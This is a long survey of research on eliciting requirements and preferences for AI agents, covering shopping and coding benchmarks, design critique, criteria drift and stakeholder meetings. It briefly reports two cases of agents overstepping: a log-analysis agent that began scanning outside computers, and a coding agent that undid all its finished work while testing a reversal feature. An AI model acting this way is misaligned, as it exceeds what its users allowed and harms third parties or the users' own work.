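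### A test with simulated shoppers

COSHOP, the shopping test based on this model, has 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is based on a real person's purchases or ratings. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds only if the shopper picks the target item from the five.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. Part of such a drop occurs because agents ask too few questions, which is a separate problem from not giving examples or explanations. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions could reveal the shopper's preferences about every feature, and 27.7% when some features needed an example or an explanation.

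| Model | Preferences the shopper had formed by the end | Shopper picked the target item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 16% |

These are averages across clothes, films and books. GPT-4.1 mini, a small and older model, did best overall, and its shoppers formed the most preferences. It typically used all five turns. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and focused on searching the catalogue, which was less useful while the shopper's preferences were still incomplete.

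Even when an agent found the target item, the shopper sometimes chose something else. One cause was that the agent's report left out or misdescribed the item's features. This mattered most for gpt-oss-120b, whose shoppers chose better when the researchers replaced its reports with complete descriptions. For the other four models, the main cause was that shoppers hadn't formed enough preferences to recognise the right item. Shoppers with complete reports and a full set of preferences picked the target more often than the agents ranked it first.

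None of the agents volunteered technical explanations, so credence features stayed locked. They did show examples, but often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the shopper asked for more detail about an item and learned nothing new. When the researchers substituted full descriptions of the examples, this model's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

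COPREF assumes that a single example or explanation is enough to form a preference, and that a preference never changes once formed. Saracay and colleagues point out that both assumptions make the simulated shoppers easier to help than real people.

Other parts of the test make it harder. Every recorded feature of the target film or book counts as a preference, about 88 for each, and a different film counts as a failure even if the shopper would have enjoyed it. The researchers also inferred the types from purchase histories, which made the author's name a credence feature for every book buyer, although few people need a technical explanation to like an author. The language model that interpreted the agents' questions was only 74% accurate, so some useful questions may not have been rewarded. The 27.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent would satisfy a real shopper, and the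 differences between conditions are more informative.

### Choosing what to explain

Explanations from agents can add to people's mental load, and it is hard to find out which ones people need. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with asking them. When offered a particular explanation, people tend to accept because they see no downside, which researchers call the "why-not mentality". When asked an open question, they have to guess what they would want in a situation they aren't in. The first problem may also have affected the sweater study, since participants could ask for as many explanations as they liked.

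Deters and colleagues suggest watching for signs of confusion instead. They asked 66 people about times they had needed an explanation from software they had recently used. From the answers, they compiled 17 signs in users' behaviour, such as going back and forth between screens, and eight in system events. Timing can also matter. One wrong password is probably a typing mistake, but several suggest the user needs help.

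An agent could use such signs when someone tries a draft. If the manager opens the diary settings three times and leaves without choosing, that is a good moment for the agent to explain what nightly checks would mean. However, people reported these signs from memory, and the signs concern explanations of how software works. Someone choosing between options for a website they don't have yet may behave differently.

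### Preferences that fail or appear partway

Sometimes a user wants something that isn't available. The test in *ACCORD* (2026) includes such cases among its 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel-booking tasks. Its simulated users have four kinds of preference. Some are firm, like a shoe size, but the user doesn't mention them until the agent asks. Others are also withheld but are flexible, so the user is partly satisfied if they aren't met. With unachievable preferences, the agent has to discover the problem, tell the user and find out what they would accept instead. Triggered preferences appear only when the agent mentions a relevant fact, such as that a flight includes a meal.

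The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the last two, counting only tasks they completed.

| Kind of preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | GPT-5.1, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld, firm | 80 | 79 | 88 | 68 |
| Withheld, flexible | 93 | 87 | 93 | 80 |
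| Unachievable | 82 | 71 | 61 | 49 |
| Triggered | 23 | 18 | 65 | 49 |

Agents handled withheld preferences fairly well, but the scores for flexible ones are inflated because users gave partial credit when an agent missed them. Even the best agent satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of the shopping tasks and about a fifth of the travel tasks.

The travel scores are the better guide to unachievable preferences because the researchers added an option that met all the user's other preferences but not their fallback, which made it hard for an agent to succeed by luck. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61 on these unachievable preferences, well below its 88 for firm preferences that it only had to ask about.

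In travel, three of the five models scored slightly worse on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones, although *ACCORD* concludes that triggered preferences were the hardest for every model in both settings. The very low shopping scores for triggered preferences are also rough estimates, since the 100 tasks contained only about 35 such preferences. Some of these were artificial. In one task, the user wants protein powder in a pack of 19 servings but says so only if the agent mentions that size. A real shopper with no view on pack sizes would be unlikely to insist on 19 servings after an agent mentioned that size.

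The researchers also told agents to decide, before every step, whether they were unsure about anything they should raise with the user. This made little difference to the GPT and Claude models, but Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7%. The instruction was unlikely to help much with triggered preferences, because an agent can be certain about everything the user has said and still not have mentioned the fact that would change the user's mind. Calculating the value of a question has the same limit, because an agent can't do this for a possibility it hasn't thought of.

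When a preference can't be met, the client has to choose what to give up, which can show a designer something that meeting the preference wouldn't. If the clinic's diary program can't share its data, the manager has to decide whether to change programs or have reception copy bookings by hand, and her choice shows which of her conditions are requirements. Users in *ACCORD* always have a fallback, but a real client might cancel the project.

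Nobody appears to have published COSHOP or *ACCORD* scores for newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which led the test based on freelance software jobs. They may well do better, though even they stopped asking questions too early in that test.

### Drafts made from a brief

A shopping agent can show people items that already exist, but an agent working on a commission has to make something to show. For *Brief2Design*, Kikuchi and Ogawa (2026) first interviewed six professional graphic designers about how they work from vague briefs. The designers said they ask the client for more information, compare the job with earlier ones and fill the remaining gaps from experience. They then explore parts of the design separately and combine the ones that work. One said that clients who have seen several logos sometimes ask for a mixture of two.

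The Brief2Design system follows similar steps. It first sorts the brief into eight cards, for details such as the audience, tone and restrictions, and suggests entries for whatever is missing. Next it proposes objects, backgrounds, wording, lettering and layouts, most with preview images. The designer picks from these, and the system combines the choices into one image. Kikuchi and Ogawa chose this order partly because earlier research found that people who see a polished image too soon can become stuck on it.

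Twelve designers tried both Brief2Design and an ordinary chatbot that used the same AI models. They had 15 minutes per task to produce two different proposals for a client.

| | Brief2Design | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Finished both proposals, tightly specified tasks | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Finished both proposals, open tasks | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Minutes per image, tightly specified tasks | 3.4 | 2.8 |
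| Minutes per image, open tasks | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The designers rated having their brief sorted into requirements 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness, and the suggested requirements 3.8. They rated choosing layouts and combining the parts lower, at 3.2 each. One said that lettering is hard to judge without the background and objects around it, and others found that the final image didn't match the previews. In some comparisons, the instructions used to generate the images varied more with Brief2Design. The researchers' measure found no more variety in the images themselves, but it may miss differences in layout. The designers rated the two systems about equally as support for creative work.

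The experiment doesn't show whether the system elicits what a client wants, because no client saw the results. When a designer accepts a suggested audience or tone, the card holds a plausible guess about the client's requirements. The cards could still help elicit the client's preferences if the designer sent them to the client to correct. The complaints about previews also suggest a limit on showing parts separately, since a client can't properly judge lettering on its own when they will only see it on a finished poster.

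Other systems produce software screens. In *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces*, Kolthoff (2026) argues that screens give clients and analysts a common language, and that more realistic ones bring better feedback but take longer to make by hand. Kolthoff developed several ways to turn a plain-language description into a prototype, either by searching existing screens or by generating new ones. One system, SERGUI, is for people working without an analyst. It finds screens that match the description, recommends further features and reorders the screens to match those features.

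If the clinic's manager typed "booking page for a small clinic", such a system might show her a waiting list she would never have asked for. Kolthoff tested whether SERGUI's recommendations were relevant and whether people found the system useful. A client may be happy to do without a relevant feature, so these tests don't show how many requirements the screens brought out.

A draft can also be a written statement of what someone wants. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), users of programming software wrote down what they wanted from it, GPT-4o rewrote their requirements to be clearer and more complete, and the users compared the two versions. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026), a review of such work, reports that these kinds of revisions came closer to what people meant and were easier to read. Such revisions would help someone who can almost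 say what they want, but not the receptionist, whose stated rule is false.

### Requirements found by running an agent

People who build AI agents often can't predict what their product will do, so they have a particular reason to run it early. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States about how they work out requirements. In the resulting theory, BARD (Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery), a team decides roughly what the agent is for, builds it, watches what it does, revises its requirements and repeats the process. Over time, the team turns a fixed description of the product into a set of tests for acceptable behaviour.

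One interviewee had worked on an agent that analysed computer logs. The team had told it to act as an analyst, and it began writing scripts to scan outside computers. The interviewee proposed rewriting its instructions. In another project, a review of failures led the team to add a requirement that the agent avoid unfounded confidence, and the product manager delayed the release.

A client would presumably have said no if asked whether the log agent should scan strangers' computers, so the requirement counts as unspoken under the direct-question test. But nobody thought of the question until the agent ran. A draft can therefore be useful even for requirements that the client could easily state.

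One interviewee described an exception, a small, clearly defined job whose first written requirements were nearly right. Cannavale and colleagues relied on what practitioners told them and did not watch the practitioners work or examine their documents. Most of the interviewees were developers, so the study is better evidence of how teams discover requirements than of whether clients agreed with those requirements.

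### Criteria that shift during grading

The tests in BARD's loop depend on somebody knowing what good behaviour looks like. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often work this out while judging outputs. Nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that writes automatic checks for a language model's output and has the user mark samples as good or bad. For most of them, the model's task was picking out names from tweets.

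As the practitioners marked more samples, they added criteria to cover new kinds of mistake and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted answers in which most entries were proper nouns. Another, who was unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People discover some of the criteria they need for grading while they are grading.

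Adding a criterion for a newly noticed mistake is much like discovering a requirement in a draft, but relaxing a criterion is harder to interpret. The two practitioners may have realised that their rule was too strict, or lowered their standards to what the model could manage. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises a similar doubt about how far people's standards really change and how far people are responding to the particular outputs they see. In that study, some kinds of criteria became less common once people looked at outputs, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention. A client should therefore write down what matters both before and after seeing a draft.

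Later tools are built on the assumption that drift will happen. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a tool that builds scoring rules from scored outputs. It looks for what outputs with the same score have in common and what separates them from the rest.

Judgements can change again when people use the work. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated answers from AI chatbots over two weeks and could later revise their ratings. Some did so after trying the advice, for example by cooking a recipe, and others after checking the answer elsewhere.

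But a changed rating doesn't always mean the person has learned something. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Individual ratings varied so much that a change of less than about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale could have been chance. The average rose by 0.44 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and the weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed about the same.

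Zhang and colleagues also used the first ratings to adjust an AI system that selected ideas. Its new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the advantage disappeared once they accounted for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. They describe that change as drifting standards, although much of it could equally be noise.

If the clinic's manager approves a list of doctors on Monday and dislikes it on Thursday, the agent should ask what has changed before it redesigns the page. She may say that two patients have phoned to ask which doctors speak Spanish. She has then learned something, and the agent has a new requirement. If she can't say what changed, the agent could show her the same list again the following week.

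## Critique and revision

A designer learns much more from some client responses to a draft than from others. Suppose the clinic's manager looks at the screen patients see after booking. If she approves it with "fine", the designer learns only that she noticed nothing wrong. If she rates it six out of ten, the designer learns that something is missing but not what. If she gives an instruction, such as "make the phone number bigger", the designer can follow it without knowing why she wants the change.

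If the manager says that a patient who has picked the wrong day won't be able to find the number to ring, she is giving a critique. She points out a fault and expresses a requirement nobody had stated before, that patients who make a mistake must be able to reach a person. That requirement also applies to screens she hasn't seen, such as the one for cancelling, while an instruction about the phone number covers only that number on one screen.

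A client can also name the wrong standard, just as the receptionist sincerely described a rule she doesn't follow. The designer can check by meeting the stated standard in another way, perhaps by putting a "Call us" button next to a small phone number. If the manager still wants the number bigger, something else is bothering her.

### Quist and Petra

In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), the philosopher Donald Schön analyses the best-known record of a design critique, a conversation between an architecture student he calls Petra and her teacher, Quist. Petra is designing a primary school on a slope and is stuck because the shape of her building won't fit the land.

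She has already discovered one thing she wants by revising the plan. Her six separate classrooms looked too small to do much with, so she joined them in pairs to make L shapes. This put neighbouring year groups together, which she realised she also preferred for educational reasons.

Quist objects to how she has set up the problem. He tells her the site is so irregular that she should impose a geometry of her own, even an arbitrary one, and break it later if necessary. He draws over her plan, steps the L shapes down the slope and comments on the results. The changes in level create nooks for the children. He approves of how a gallery that had seemed minor begins to tie the building together. By the end, the two are judging the school by how people would move through it and what they would see, as well as by how it fits the slope.

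These discoveries are unexpected, like those architects make when sketching alone, but here a second person explains why they matter. Quist draws something, notices a consequence and judges it by a standard he hadn't mentioned until then, rather than starting with a list that includes nooks and a gallery.

But this was a single teaching session with no client. Quist did most of the talking and drawing, and a student has good reasons to accept her teacher's standards. The people who would run the school might have cared more about heating bills than about nooks.

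Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Nonlinear Collaboration between Human and AI Agents*, studied a more equal exchange between 12 experienced designers working in pairs. One designer presented a graphic design with a vague request for changes, and the other spent up to five minutes alone thinking of changes. The pair then had ten minutes to agree on what to do, and later swapped roles. Requirements changed as they worked, and the designers learned more about what they needed through trial and error. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to teaching, although nobody was paying for the work here either.

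### Critique of one draft or several

A designer can ask for a critique after each draft or show several drafts together. *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) compared these approaches in an experiment with 33 people, mostly students and none of them professional designers. Each made five draft web advertisements for a design magazine and then a final one. One group received a critique after every draft, while the other received critiques on three drafts together, then on two more. Both groups had the same amount of time and received the same number of critiques.

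The researchers ran all 33 final advertisements online for 15 days. Four of the magazine's editors and three advertising professionals also rated them without knowing which group had made each one.

| | Several drafts together | After each draft |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million showings | 445.0 | 397.9 |
| Average rating, out of 50 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Designers who took the critique as negative | 0 of 16 | 8 of 17 |

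People who got critiques on several drafts together also made more varied drafts. Dow and colleagues think comparing critiques helped them learn general principles, and that people with only one draft took criticism more personally. The advantage in clicks and ratings is modest, and the difference in ratings is at the edge of statistical significance. Clicks are also a poor guide to what a client would accept. The advertisement with the fourth-best click rate didn't mention the magazine, and the raters ranked it 32nd out of 33.

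The experiment didn't measure elicitation. Before it began, professionals had written about 50 statements of general design principles, and an experimenter chose three that suited each draft. These critiques could teach someone about layout but couldn't reveal anything new about what the magazine wanted. Nobody counted requirements or asked the editors which advertisement they would publish.

A follow-up with 30 people tested whether the content of the critique mattered. With about the same number of showings, advertisements made with well-chosen critique statements got 203 clicks, those made with no critique got 179, and those made with randomly chosen statements got 157. A critique that doesn't fit the draft may be worse than none, although the raters slightly preferred the advertisements made with random statements to those made with no critique.

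The best reason to show a client several drafts comes from a study by Tohidi and colleagues, which Dow and colleagues describe. People who saw only one prototype held back harsh comments to avoid offending the designer, and those who saw several were more critical. An agent has no feelings to hurt, but a client who sees only one finished-looking page may still assume it is too late to object.

### "Like this, but cheaper"

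Comparing options also helps people who are searching for something that already exists. In example-critiquing, a recommender system shows a few items and the user responds to one, for instance with "like this, but cheaper". The system adds a preference for lower prices to its model of the user and shows new items. The user doesn't need to know in advance which features will matter, because they can notice them while looking at the examples.

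The method can miss preferences if the system shows only the items that best fit what the user has already said, because those items may all be alike in other ways. For example, if a student asks for a cheap flat and sees five cheap flats that are all unfurnished, nothing prompts her to mention furniture.

Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, added examples to fix this. They chose items that were not the best match for the user's stated preferences but would probably become the best if the user stated one more preference. In the student's case, that might be a furnished flat that costs slightly more. Seeing it gives her a reason to mention furniture if she cares about it, and she can ignore the flat if she doesn't.

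They tested the idea with simulated users and with real people looking for student housing. People who saw the suggestions stated more preferences and were more likely to find the option they liked best, with a relative increase of up to 78%. To judge whether people had chosen well, the researchers let them look through all the flats afterwards and checked whether they changed their minds. This is a better test than asking whether they were satisfied, because someone can be satisfied with a flat only because they haven't seen a better one.

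Commissioning a booking site is harder than searching for a flat because nobody can look through every possible site. But an agent could use the same idea when it chooses what to show. It could show the manager two pages that fit the request and one with a waiting list, instead of three that all fit.

### What an edit reveals

Sometimes the client changes the draft instead of commenting on it. *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent could learn from both comments and changes. In the paper, *Uₜ(x)* is how good a draft *x* seems to the client at time *t*. Neither the client nor the agent knows this function, so the agent keeps an estimate of it, *Ûₜ*. The agent tries to make the draft that scores highest on the estimate while also using the client's reactions to improve the estimate.

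If the client changes draft *x* into *x′*, the agent can treat the edit as evidence about the difference

*Uₜ(x′) − Uₜ(x)*

Presumably this is positive, or the client wouldn't have bothered. To learn anything that applies to other drafts, the agent also has to work out which features made the difference. In the simplest version, each feature has a fixed weight *w*, and the value of an edit is the sum of the changes it made:

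*U(x′) − U(x) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …*

Here *Δ₁* is how much the first feature changed. Suppose the agent drafts a reminder that reads "This is to remind you of your appointment at the diabetes clinic tomorrow at ten", and the manager cuts it to "You have an appointment tomorrow at ten". The edit shortened the message and removed the reason for the visit. The agent knows only that the two changes together were an improvement. If it concludes that she likes short messages, its next reminder might read "Diabetes clinic, 10am", which is shorter but breaks patients' confidentiality. It could find out which change mattered to her by asking why she made the cut, or by showing her a long message that leaves out the reason for the visit.

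The function includes *t* because the client's goals may change, so an edit from last week may no longer reflect what she wants. Dutta and colleagues also distinguish hard constraints, which a solution must meet to be valid, from soft constraints, which make it more or less desirable. This is close to the difference between a requirement and a preference, and a single edit doesn't show which one the client is expressing. For example, the manager might have tolerated a long reminder but would have refused one that named the diabetes clinic.

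In one example, a person asks for a program that simulates a double pendulum. The system writes two specifications. The person picks one and edits it, and the system turns the choice and the edits into written rules. It uses these rules to choose between more detailed designs, then writes two programs for the person to judge.

The paper proposes this but doesn't test whether people end up with better programs. It cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which learning preferences from users' edits worked better than methods that relied only on prompting, but on simpler writing tasks. Coding tests have only recently begun to include user edits. *SWE-Touch* (2026) has a simulated user change the code in a way that conflicts with the task while the agent is still working. In the earlier interactive coding tests it reviews, users could only send messages.

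### Feedback while agents write code

Programmers rarely give an agent all their requirements at once. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with this by taking 75 programming tasks with complete instructions and giving the instructions to a simulated user instead of the agent. The simulated user starts with a vague request, then looks at the agent's code, criticises it and adds requirements one at a time. Its manner is based on the most common kind of user in a large collection of real coding sessions, who writes short, blunt messages and cares about exact details.

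| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved through feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 19% |

The best models solved about half as many tasks through feedback, at more than twice the cost. They usually learned what the user wanted. GPT-5.5 and both Claude models eventually addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, but their code often didn't work. GPT-5.5 classified the reasons for 287 failures. About a third of its labels were for technical mistakes, and another third were for requirements that the agent had received earlier but never implemented. About 12% were for requirements that the simulated user had forgotten to mention, which is a fault in the test.

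Much of the drop may come from getting the requirements second-hand, from a user who can leave out or reword details, and not only from getting them piecemeal. The researchers also tried a neutral simulated user that gave its requirements more readily, in about half as many messages as the fussy one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved 29% of the tasks with this user, only four to seven percentage points more than with the fussy user and still far below their scores with full instructions.

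Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Together* from real users' recorded sessions. They searched 11,260 sessions for ones they could reconstruct and test, and kept 109. A simulated user has the original user's aims and speaks up only when the agent's work calls for it. Human judges comparing simulated and real conversations mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

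The researchers measured how much steering each agent needed:

*User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges*

A user corrects the agent by saying that something is wrong, and nudges it by only hinting at the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs and needed 1.38 corrections, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17. Across all seven models, those that succeeded more often needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. This is partly expected, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct.

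The measure leaves out new requirements, which the researchers count separately as requests. This makes sense for measuring how much trouble an agent causes, but a low score is little evidence of how well the agent elicits preferences. If the clinic's manager sees a good draft and asks for a waiting list, the agent has made no mistake, and the draft has helped elicit a new requirement.

*SWE-Together* also shows how much a test of finished work can miss. Even the original solutions from the recorded sessions passed only about 78% of the time. Roughly a third of the goals they failed concerned the process, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing or explaining the change to the user. Finished code can't show whether the programmer did those things, but a user might reject the work if the programmer didn't.

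These users, like the simulated clients in the tests of clarifying questions, know their aims before the agent starts. Neither kind of test can therefore measure how often a real client would discover a requirement by criticising a draft, as Petra did with her classrooms.

### Instructions spread over several messages

Before these tests, Laban and Hayashi (2025) had found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that language models do worse when instructions arrive in pieces. They split up complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. In one example, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes.

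All 15 models did worse this way, with an average drop of 39%, and they lost accuracy even with only two messages. Models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, offer a full solution too early and then stick with it when new information arrived. A human designer can also become attached to an early idea, but can usually recognise when a client has just ruled it out.

The simulated users were unusually passive. They supplied the next piece of information, but *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that they didn't object when the model made a wrong assumption. The paper attributes the loss mainly to models misreading what users mean, and it reports substantial improvement when another system rewrites the user's messages to clarify their intent. A client who gives proper critiques would clarify some of that intent herself.

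Newer models do better but still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated its test. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the test with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, 13.7 points out of 100, compared with 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) let models look up documents and still found an average loss with every search method it tried, partly because splitting a question into pieces led the search to different documents.

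Li, Li and colleagues also tested whether models are misled by their own earlier replies. They replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failed conversations but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail, though some answers would have changed anyway on a second attempt. It helped most when the model had to call software functions and hurt results on programming tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code worth keeping. An agent revising a draft likewise needs to build on its earlier work without repeating assumptions the client has rejected.

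There is less evidence about the GPT-6 generation, and it is mixed. In *PersonaCodeBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 programming tasks with extra requirements from simulated users, such as a student who needs an explanation or a shop owner who can't install software. GPT-6 Luna solved 45% of the tasks without the extra requirements. With them, it satisfied everything in 19% of the tasks when the requirements emerged gradually and in 20% when it got them all at the start. The extra requirements made the tasks harder, but learning them late seemed to make little difference. These results come from a single run, and even when the agent knew the requirements from the start, it still had to satisfy the user one step at a time.

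In some of the failures, a new requirement led the agent to undo finished work. One shop owner wanted to be able to reverse the agent's changes. The agent tested this by reversing them, so none of its changes were left at the final check.

More rounds of feedback can also help a great deal. In *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), agents fixing software bugs solved 10–32% of 72 tasks after one message from a simulated user, and 57–82% within eight. GPT-6 Astra rose from 12.5% to 81.9%, the highest final score. The rise is partly due to the test's design, because 22 of the tasks had a second bug that the user raised only later. The test also didn't measure how the agents would have done with complete information from the start. But the results do show that recent agents can recover from a poor first attempt when told what is wrong.

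The simulated user in *UserSWE* was also more realistic than most. Wu, Luo and colleagues modeled it on 13,530 real sessions, in which only 19% of users began by describing the problem clearly and suggesting the right cause. Others were vague, offered no explanation or blamed the wrong part of the program. Three of the four agents tested both ways did somewhat worse when the simulated user varied like this than when it was always clear and correct. An agent should therefore treat a client's complaint as good evidence that something is wrong, but weaker evidence of what to change.

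These findings, like SWE-Clar's results on questions asked during coding, suggest that an agent shouldn't rely on the conversation as its only record of what a client wants. They don't mean that she should save all her critiques for the end, when changes are most expensive. Laban's team recommends that when a conversation goes wrong, the user should have the model summarise all the requests so far and start a new conversation from the summary. The clinic's manager should read that summary before the agent uses it, because anything missing from the summary will also be missing from the new conversation.

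## Stakeholder meetings and conflicting requirements

The clinic's manager can correct a summary of her own requests, but she may miss mistakes in a summary of what the doctors and the receptionist want. They still disagree about how many appointments to hold back for patients who phone, and the designer has only talked to them separately so far.

### What a meeting adds

Suppose the designer gets them all together for an hour. A doctor says online booking would be handy for blood tests. This reminds the receptionist that a courier collects the samples at eleven, so the site mustn't offer blood tests after half past ten. She hadn't mentioned this in her interview because nothing had brought it to mind, and the doctor didn't know when the courier came.

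The receptionist also explains that older patients mostly ring before nine and that the phone is quiet by lunchtime. The doctors offer to hold back four appointments each, provided the site releases any left at noon. Nobody had suggested this in an interview, because the designer had asked each of them only what they wanted. When the manager says "That's settled, then", everyone looks at the senior doctor, who nods. The designer now knows that the person who commissioned the site can't approve this part alone.

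The designer could have found the dispute without a meeting, by comparing her interview notes and seeing that the work couldn't meet two people's conditions at once. Resolving a dispute takes a condition that both people will accept, or that someone has the authority to impose. An interviewer can carry facts and offers between them, but she can't make a concession on anyone's behalf. How the clinic resolves the dispute also matters later. If the senior doctor had overruled the receptionist, the designer would have had a clear requirement, but the receptionist might have kept her phone appointments by booking them under invented names.

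### Methods for reaching agreement

Facilitated meetings are about as common as interviews in software projects. One well-known format is Joint Application Design, which IBM developed in the late 1970s. A senior sponsor sets the scope and chooses the participants. A facilitator talks to them beforehand to find likely disagreements and prepares an agenda. In the workshop, which may last several days, users and developers go step by step through the work the system will support, while a scribe records decisions and open questions. The sponsor rules on anything the group can't settle, and the participants check the final document. The format works best if participants can make commitments for their departments, because people who have to ask their boss first can't resolve a dispute themselves.

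Barry Boehm, who ran the student experiment on specifying and prototyping, designed a negotiation method called WinWin. Each stakeholder writes down their "win conditions", the results that would make the project a success for them. The group records every conflict between these conditions as an issue, proposes options for resolving it and adopts one as an agreement. They finish when agreements cover all the win conditions and no issues remain open. This stopping rule is a useful check on whether the group has skipped something, but it covers only the people taking part, so a negotiation could satisfy it even if the outcome is very bad for the clinic's patients.

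Horst Rittel, known for his work on wicked problems, developed a way to map a dispute with Werner Kunz in 1970. The map starts with an issue, phrased as a question. Positions are possible answers to it, and arguments support or oppose each position. For the issue "How many appointments should the site hold back for phone callers?", the clinic's map might look like this:

| Position | Argument for | Argument against |
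|---|---|---|
| None | Patients online see every free time | Many older patients only phone |
| Half | Callers can nearly always get a time | Some appointments may go unused |
| Four per doctor until noon | Callers get a fair chance, and unused times go online | People who phone in the afternoon may find nothing left |

The last argument raises the new issue of what reception should offer afternoon callers. The map records the reasons for a choice but doesn't determine which position is chosen. An agent that knows only the rule "four per doctor until noon" might later move the release time to eight o'clock to fill more appointments, though the map would show that this breaks the agreement.

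Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions on computer systems that would change their members' jobs. Workers and designers study the current work together, build mock-ups, use them to act out a working day, and then revise them. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, newspaper typographers tried out mock-ups of equipment that didn't exist yet. Acting out the work can expose tacit requirements that wouldn't come up in a discussion, such as the receptionist's rule for spacing out patients. Participatory design also has a political aim, in that workers are meant to share in the decisions rather than just supply information to the people who make them, as they would in an ordinary consultation.

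### Meetings compared with separate interviews

Meetings seem to have little advantage for collecting needs. In the early 1990s, the marketing researchers Abbie Griffin and John Hauser reported a comparison of focus groups and individual interviews about office equipment. A two-hour group uncovered about half of the known customer needs, and so did two one-hour interviews. Each group had six to eight customers, so each customer had less time to speak, and hearing the others apparently didn't prompt enough new needs to make up for that. But the customers in a focus group don't have to agree on anything, so the comparison doesn't show whether meetings help resolve disputes.

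In brainstorming experiments, people who list ideas alone and then pool them usually produce more ideas than the same number of people talking together, partly because only one person in a group can speak at a time. A dominant speaker makes this worse. If the senior doctor talks for forty minutes, the receptionist may never get to mention the courier.

Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When each member knew some of the best candidate's strengths that the others didn't, most groups chose someone else, even though they could have worked out the right answer by pooling what they knew.

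People can also seem to agree when they don't. Everyone at the clinic might agree to keep "some appointments" for callers, while the doctors imagine two a day and the receptionist imagines twenty. People may also stay quiet because they think they are alone in objecting. Even a good discussion can't represent people who aren't there, or show how work is actually done when participants describe it inaccurately, as the ship surveyors at DNV did.

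A sensible compromise is to get each person's views separately, by interview or in writing, and then meet to deal with the conflicts. The designer can check for false agreement at the end by asking each person what the site should do at nine o'clock on a busy Monday.

### An agent with several users

An agent that takes instructions only from the manager may never learn that the others disagree with her. Some agents can now hear from a whole team. Anthropic's *How is a multiplayer agent different from traditional AI tools?* describes agents with their own identity and memory instead of acting as an extension of one person. Such an agent could hear from the doctors directly, but would then have to decide what to do when their instructions conflict with the receptionist's.

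Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, argue that language models are poorly prepared for this because developers mostly train them to satisfy one user at a time. They describe the agent's task as choosing the action *a* that gives the largest value of

*Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a)*

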